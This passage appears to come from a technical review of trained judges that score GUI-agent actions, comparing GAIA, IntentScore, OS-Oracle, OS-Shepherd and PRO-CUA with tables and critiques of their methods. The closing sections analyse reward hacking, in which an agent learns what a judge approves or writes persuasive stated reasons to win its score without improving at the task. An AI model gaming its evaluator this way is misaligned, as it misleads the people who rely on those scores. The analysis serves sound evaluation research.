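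Suppose a person demonstrated the alarm task by setting the time, tapping "Repeat", ticking five days, confirming them and tapping "Save". On the alarm page, "Repeat" is the right action. A developer could get a wrong one from any of four sources:

| Source | Example on the alarm page | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An altered demonstration | Tap an empty part of the page | Few agents make this mistake |
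| A neighbouring step | Tick "Monday" | The list of days isn't open yet |
| An agent's own attempt | Tap "Save" | Valid alternatives also count as wrong |
| A human label | Tap "Save", marked as a mistake | Slow to collect |

In *GAIA*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) object to creating examples of wrong actions by altering demonstrations (such as clicking at random points, borrowing actions from other tasks or cutting runs short), because real agents fail differently. They instead had two versions of the UI-TARS agent act on recorded phone screens and compared each action with the demonstration. After balancing, the dataset had about 134,000 correct actions and 137,000 wrong ones. In a sample of 300 wrong actions, 64% were clicks.

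These labels mark some wrong actions as right and some right actions as wrong. A click counted as right if it landed within 14% of the screen distance from the demonstrated point, so on a tall phone a click on a neighbouring row could count as right. Tapping a Back icon counted as wrong if the demonstrator had used the system's Back button.

There is some evidence that realistic mistakes make better training data. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B used GAIA's judge to choose among eight candidates, the share of steps that matched the demonstration rose by 2.8 points. The gain was only 0.3 points with ten candidates and the judge from *UI-Genie*, which Wang and colleagues count among those trained on altered data. The two judges differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using realistic mistakes.

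### Relevance and correctness in IntentScore

In *IntentScore*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a desktop judge on 398,828 steps from AgentNet, a collection of runs on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu with each step labeled for correctness. They trained it first on steps from all three systems, then on the 77,448 Ubuntu steps alone.

IntentScore is far smaller than the other judges in this section. Existing models, which stay fixed, convert the screenshot and the text into lists of numbers. About 13 million trainable parameters then combine these into a vector *s* for the situation (the screen, the task and the last three steps) and a vector *a* for the candidate action (its description, code, coordinates and stated reason). The score f(s, a) measures how similar the two vectors are. Scoring a candidate takes under a millisecond on an ordinary processor, though this presumably excludes the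 time the fixed models take.

Training combines two objectives. The first teaches the judge which action belongs to which situation:

L_align = −log [exp f(sᵢ, aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f(sᵢ, aⱼ)]

The sum covers the 1,024 actions in a training batch, and a mirrored term matches situations to actions. Most of the other actions come from unrelated screens, so the judge can do well by learning relevance. That isn't enough to reject "Save", which is as relevant to the alarm page as "Repeat". The second objective therefore compares a correct action a⁺ with a wrong one a⁻:

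L_margin = max(0, m − f(s, a⁺) + f(s, a⁻))

The margin m was 0.20 in the final version. If the right action scores 0.50 and the wrong one 0.45, the loss is 0.15. The loss is zero when the right action scores at least 0.20 higher than the wrong one. The wrong actions are neighbouring steps from the same task and steps labelled "incorrect".

Chen and colleagues compared the objectives in an early version. The first two columns give the share of pairs in which the correct action scored higher than a wrong one, and the last gives the average score difference between correct actions and those labelled incorrect.

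| Objective | Against a neighbouring step | Against a labelled mistake | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 86.6% | 91.7% | 0.005 |
| Margin only | 88.2% | 84.5% | 0.008 |
| Both | 88.6% | 93.5% | 0.046 |

A larger model, better use of the stated reasons, and the Windows and macOS data raised the first two figures to 97.5% and 99.7%. Putting the stated reason into the candidate's vector gave the largest single gain on neighbouring steps, 4.7 points.

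The judge depends heavily on the agent's written reasons and reflections. In the version trained for relevance only, removing them lowered accuracy on neighbouring steps by 8.0 points, while removing the screenshot lowered it by only 1.5. Without the screenshot, the judge still had a written description of the screen. Even so, it might give a high score to a tap on "Save" with the reason "store the weekday alarm" when that reason is false.

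The stated reason can also be informative. In one run, an agent had to return to a document called "Answer.docx". Its default action was Alt+Tab, which might have opened a different window. IntentScore gave Alt+Tab a score of 0.401, compared with 0.637 for a click on the "Window" menu, which lists the open documents by name.

Chen and colleagues also tried a plain classifier that labels each action right or wrong. On new tasks, it picked the correct action in only 7.3% of pairs. They attribute this to memorisation, but memorisation alone should leave the classifier near 50%, so it seems that either ties counted as failures or the scores were reversed. Training a model to label actions right or wrong can work, since Wang and colleagues did so for GAIA, and Tang and colleagues did so as part of training their direct ranker.

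### IntentScore on live tasks

In the live test, Agent S3 proposed three actions per step on 361 OSWorld tasks. A program merged identical actions and clicks less than 20 pixels apart, then executed the highest-scoring action. If every score was below 0.10, the agent kept its default choice.

| How the action was chosen | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Agent's default | 45.2% |
| At random | 44.2% |
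| By the agent's own language model | 45.8% |
| By the relevance-only judge | 48.0% |
| By IntentScore | 52.1% |

The gain of 6.9 points amounts to about 25 tasks. OSWorld's tasks were not in the training data, and its scripts check the final state of the machine, so the result is stronger evidence than the pairwise test. However, Chen and colleagues report no error bars. They also deliberately used a limited agent, with a small planning model and no ability to act by writing code, and a stronger agent would probably gain less.

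### One word or a written argument

GAIA's judge, a trained version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, labels each candidate action "correct" or "wrong" in a single token. The probability it assigns to "correct" is the action's score. The agent executes the highest-scoring action judged correct, or its first proposal if the judge rejects them all.

In a second round, Wang and colleagues had the agents act again with the judge's help. The agents' new right and wrong actions added about 81,000 examples for training a second judge. The table shows the share of recorded steps on which the chosen action matched the demonstration, without a judge and with the second judge choosing among eight candidates.

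| Agent | AndroidControl | GUI-Odyssey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.2% → 18.8% | 11.4% → 14.5% |
| Doubao | 62.4% → 66.0% | 43.8% → 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.6% → 63.8% | 40.2% → 44.8% |
| UI-TARS 1.0 | 58.2% → 67.1% | 43.3% → 56.3% |
| UI-TARS 1.5 | 55.8% → 65.6% | 32.9% → 50.2% |

The judge helped every agent, but the two UI-TARS models gained 9 to 17 points and the others only 3 to 6. The judge was trained on those two models' mistakes, which may explain much of the difference. A developer who trains a judge on one proposer's errors should therefore expect it to help less with a different proposer. The second round added only 0.9 points on average on AndroidControl and 1.3 on GUI-Odyssey.

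Wang and colleagues argue that judging an action is an intuitive task that long reasoning can make worse. They cite biological research on human judgement and a direct comparison of two judges. A judge trained to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict classified 70.8% of actions correctly, compared with 83.6% for the second-round judge. When used with UI-TARS 1.5 on GUI-Odyssey, the reasoning judge raised the share of correct steps from 32.9% to 44.1%, while the second-round judge raised it to 50.2%.

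The comparison is unfair to the reasoning judge, which was trained on 30,000 examples, while the one-word judge was trained on about 350,000. The training methods also differed, since the reasoning judge used reinforcement learning and the one-word judge used ordinary supervised training. Wang and colleagues justify the smaller set by saying that reinforcement learning needs less data, but they don't test whether more would have helped. A fair test would train both judges on the same examples.

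The case for speed is stronger, because written reasoning would lengthen judging, which is already the slower step. With eight candidates, judging took 2.0 seconds and proposing took 1.3, even though the judge writes only a single word. This contradicts the paper's claim that proposing takes the most time.

### Critiques that the agent has to use

OS-Oracle-7B, the judge trained in *OS-Oracle*, writes a critique before answering "Yes" or "No". Its training data contain about 163,000 right actions and 151,000 wrong ones from seven datasets, with 58% from phones, 23% from desktops and 19% from websites. When the judge rejects an action, the agent reads the critique before proposing a replacement.

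Standard reinforcement learning sometimes produced critiques that contradicted the judge's verdicts. In one case, an agent was about to tap "Get started" in an audio recorder. The critique was that the tap was wrong, but the verdict was "Yes". *OS-Oracle* therefore uses a training method designed to keep the critique consistent with the verdict.

The table shows the percentage of live tasks completed with three judges. GUI-Critic-R1, an earlier judge trained on about 11,000 phone examples, also reasons in writing.

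| Agent and benchmark | No judge | OS-Oracle-7B | GUI-Critic-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, OSWorld | 29.2 | 31.0 | 24.2 | 28.5 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, AndroidWorld | 31.6 | 33.6 | 31.0 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, OSWorld | 5.0 | 11.6 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, AndroidWorld | 22.4 | 31.9 | 29.4 | 24.0 |

GUI-Critic-R1 raised Qwen's score by 7 points on phones but lowered UI-TARS's score by 5 points on desktops, which GUI-Critic-R1's training didn't cover. OS-Oracle-7B raised the agent's score in all four cases, though the gain for UI-TARS on AndroidWorld amounts to about two tasks.

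*OS-Oracle* attributes UI-TARS's small gains to the agent, which makes little use of critiques because it follows instructions poorly. This is plausible, since a correct "No" doesn't help if the agent proposes the same tap again. Qwen also had more room to improve because it completed fewer tasks on its own. A judge that chooses among existing candidates, as IntentScore does, doesn't need the agent to interpret criticism.

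### Why 97.5% accuracy gained 6.9 points

A rough calculation shows how far apart the two figures for IntentScore are. The runs averaged about 19 steps. If every step had the same independent chance *e* of ruining the task, then

task success = (1 − e)^19

A success rate of 45.2% implies that e was 4.1%, and a rate of 52.1% implies 3.4%. On this estimate, the judge prevented only about 18% of the fatal mistakes. By contrast, a judge that was right on 97.5% of pairs would pick the one correct action out of three about 95% of the time, if its errors on the two pairs were independent.

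The pairwise test is probably much easier than the live task. Its harder version takes the wrong action from the step just before or after the correct one. If the correct action is tapping "Repeat" on the alarm page, the wrong action is either setting the time, which the agent has already done, or ticking a day, which isn't possible yet. The test wouldn't use "Save" as the wrong action, because it comes several steps later. The test with labelled mistakes also takes its wrong action from another step of the same task. In both tests, a judge can reject many of the wrong actions because they don't fit the screen.

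On a live step, every candidate responds to the same screen, so that clue largely disappears. The score differences are consistent with this. In the early version trained with both objectives, correct actions scored on average 0.251 higher than neighbouring steps, but only 0.046 higher than actions labelled incorrect.

The candidates also limit the gain. On 33.5% of the 6,826 live steps, all three were identical, and on some of the others, presumably none was right. One way to avoid this is to list the possible actions by rule, as V-Droid does. *Advancing Mobile GUI Agents* explains that this is practical on touchscreens because they need only a few basic actions: click, long press, scroll, type and clear text. The agent must still enter the right text.

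Chen and colleagues also note that Agent S3 writes longer blocks of code than those in the training data and formats its plans differently, so a program has to extract the fields IntentScore needs. Mistakes then accumulate, because one bad choice leads to a screen unlike any in the training runs, and the next score is less reliable there.

IntentScore replaced the agent's default action 2,116 times, about six times per task, for a net gain of 25 completed tasks. Many of those replacements probably made no difference, because the default would also have worked, and some must have done harm.

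Higher offline accuracy went with a larger gain in these tests. The relevance-only judge, with 86.6% accuracy, produced a gain of 2.8 points, and the judge with 97.5% accuracy produced a gain of 6.9. Offline accuracy is therefore useful for comparing versions of one judge, but not for predicting how many more tasks an agent will complete.

### OS-Shepherd, a cheaper judge of whole runs

Training can also reduce general models' leniency when judging finished runs. Sun and colleagues trained two judges for this task, OS-Shepherd-9B and OS-Shepherd-35B, and tested them on the OSReward benchmark.

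Sun and colleagues used strong general models to label the training runs because human labels would have been too expensive. They kept a run only if the models agreed almost unanimously, which left about 85% of the runs, and they kept a model's written reasoning along with the verdict. As with voting, this filter doesn't remove mistakes that all the models make. If every model misses an unsaved file, the run enters the data as a success, and the new judge learns to miss unsaved files too.

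Training had two stages:

1. In supervised training on 96,600 examples, the judge learned to reproduce the agreed verdicts and the reasoning behind them.
2. In reinforcement learning, it practised on false successes that it judged correctly on some attempts but not on others.

The second stage uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to the same case and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The judge would learn nothing from a case it always gets wrong, because no answer would score above the average, so it makes sense to select cases it sometimes gets right.

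The table compares the results with those of general models. The last column gives accuracy on the benchmark's hard subset.

| Judge | Accuracy | False acceptance | False rejection | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 11.1% | 8.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 12.2% | 8.2% | 67.3% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.1% | 14.0% | 13.4% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 86.1% | 19.8% | 6.2% | 56.3% |
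| OS-Shepherd-35B | 85.6% | 13.8% | 15.0% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, untrained | 82.2% | 25.5% | 7.6% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 76.7% | 40.1% | 1.1% | 39.4% |

Training improved the smaller judge greatly. Its false acceptances fell by 26 points, while its false rejections rose by 12. In the larger judge, training mostly replaced one kind of error with the other, and it ended up no more accurate than the smaller judge on the full set. Both trained judges are about as accurate as GPT-5 mini, but stricter. On the hard subset, the smaller judge still accepted 42% of the failed runs.

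Judging all 1,019 runs cost about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8, $45 with GPT-5.5 and $1.36 with OS-Shepherd-9B. Sun and colleagues estimate that a modest training run for an agent would need 51,200 verdicts, costing about $4,000, $2,300 and $68 respectively. The three or four extra points of accuracy from the two more expensive judges are probably worth the price for a few hundred verdicts, but OS-Shepherd-9B may be the only affordable choice for repeated training runs.

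The improvement carried over to runs from OSWorld and AndroidWorld, where the OS-Shepherd models agreed with the benchmarks' scripts more often than any other open model. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this supports the whole recipe and doesn't isolate the effect of the second stage. OS-Shepherd-9B scored 44.1% at rating how well the actions in a successful run matched the intent of the task, below the 50% that a judge would get by giving every run the top rating.

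### Training an agent on a judge's verdicts

A judge used in training can make itself unnecessary at run time, because the agent learns to propose the approved actions on its own. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-CUA*, did this with web agents, repeating the following loop ten times:

1. The agent attempts 256 tasks on live websites, and the system records every situation it reaches.
2. For each recorded situation, the agent generates several new candidate actions without executing them.
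3. A judge grades each candidate 1 or 0 from the request, the earlier actions and a screenshot that marks where the action would land.
4. GRPO makes the actions that scored above their group's average more likely and the others less likely.

The agent practises on situations caused by its own mistakes, such as getting stuck on a page. Demonstrations rarely include these situations. The judge can also approve a valid action that no demonstrator took.

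The table gives the percentage of tasks completed by Qwen3-VL-4B after different kinds of training.

| Training | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 18.1 | 16.7 |
| Imitating its own successful runs | 29.7 | 26.4 | 23.7 |
| Reward for matching actions in those runs | 34.7 | 27.8 | 29.9 |
| Judge's grades (PRO-CUA) | 42.4 | 34.7 | 28.8 |

The judge's grades gave the best results on two of the three benchmarks, and on all three for the 8-billion-parameter version of the model. Much of the advantage seems to come from the extra data in failed runs, which the judge can use but the matching method cannot. When He and colleagues limited the judge to situations from successful runs, WebVoyager success was about 37%, two percentage points above matching.

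### What a lenient judge teaches

Ignoring the final scaling that GRPO usually applies, the training signal for candidate k is its advantage, the difference between its grade and the group's average:

Aₖ = rₖ − r̄

Suppose a share p of the candidates is right, and the judge accepts right actions at rate R and wrong ones at rate F. The average advantages are then

right action: (1 − p)(R − F)

wrong action: −p(R − F)

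If the judge's mistakes are random, leniency slows the agent's learning but doesn't reverse its direction. For example, R − F is 0.7 for a judge with R = 0.9 and F = 0.2, but only 0.38 for a more lenient judge with R = 0.98 and F = 0.6. If a judge accepts every candidate in a group, all the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from that situation.

Consistent mistakes do more damage. Suppose the agent samples eight actions on the alarm page: "Repeat" three times, "Save" four times and waiting once.

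| Judge | "Repeat" | "Save" | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts only "Repeat" | +0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| Accepts "Repeat" and "Save" | +0.125 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| Accepts only "Save" | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The second judge is lenient, and training on it mainly teaches the agent not to wait. It reinforces "Save" as strongly as "Repeat", and because "Save" came up more often, the agent may well favour it. The third judge is not lenient and rejects half the candidates, but it teaches the agent exactly the wrong action. A judge's overall acceptance rate therefore doesn't show whether the judge is safe to train on.

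He et al. compared two real judges with different acceptance rates. Qwen3-VL-4B approved over 70% of the actions and GPT-5 mini about 50%, yet the agents trained on their grades completed nearly the same share of WebVoyager tasks, 36.6% and 36.8% respectively. They conclude that training tolerates a judge's errors better than selection does, because errors average out over many situations during training, whereas a single error in selection determines which action the agent executes.

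That holds for random errors. If a judge accepts "Save" on every form with an unset field, averaging won't remove the error, and the agent will repeat it in each new app. The test may also have been easy, since it used only situations from successful runs. Nobody labelled the individual actions, so it's unclear how many of Qwen's extra approvals were mistakes. Qwen may have been right to approve some actions that GPT-5 mini rejected.

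### Learning the task or learning the judge

An agent can also raise its reward by learning what the judge tends to approve, without getting better at its tasks. One sign of this would be that the judge's approval keeps rising while independently checked success stalls. He and colleagues' results can't rule this out, because GPT-5 decided whether the trained agents had succeeded, and it could make the same mistakes as the judges used in training, especially GPT-5 mini.

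A judge's inputs affect how easily an agent can exploit it. PRO-CUA's judge apparently grades each action without the agent's reasoning, so the agent has little to gain from a persuasive explanation. IntentScore would be a riskier source of reward because it relies on the agent's stated reason, and an agent trained on its scores could learn to write better reasons for the same actions.

Shang and colleagues provide a more independent check. They trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on OSWorld tasks in Chrome and in LibreOffice's presentation and spreadsheet programs, with the benchmark's scripts deciding success. Their judge scores each action and the group of actions it belongs to from 0 to 1, then multiplies the two. Half the resulting advantage is added to the one from the scripts:

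total advantage = outcome advantage + 0.5 × process advantage

The judge is stricter when it multiplies the two scores than when it adds them. On key desktop actions, it accepted 26% of the bad ones with multiplication and 47% with addition, because under addition a useful group could raise the score of a useless action.

| Training | Tasks completed (mean of three runs) |
|---|---|
| None | 22.6% |
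| Scripts only | 30.4% |
| Scripts and SeekJudge's step scores | 31.4% |
| Scripts and Shang and colleagues' step scores | 34.5% |

The scripts determined these percentages, so the last 4.1 points can't come merely from the agent learning which actions the judge approves. The outcome reward also limits how much an agent can gain from approved steps that don't help complete the task. On runs in which people had labelled every step, the judge found 57% of the errors, and only 31% of its warnings were right. A noisy judge can evidently still help when paired with a reliable outcome check. However, Shang and colleagues trained and tested the agent on the same three applications, so the gain may be smaller in unfamiliar software.
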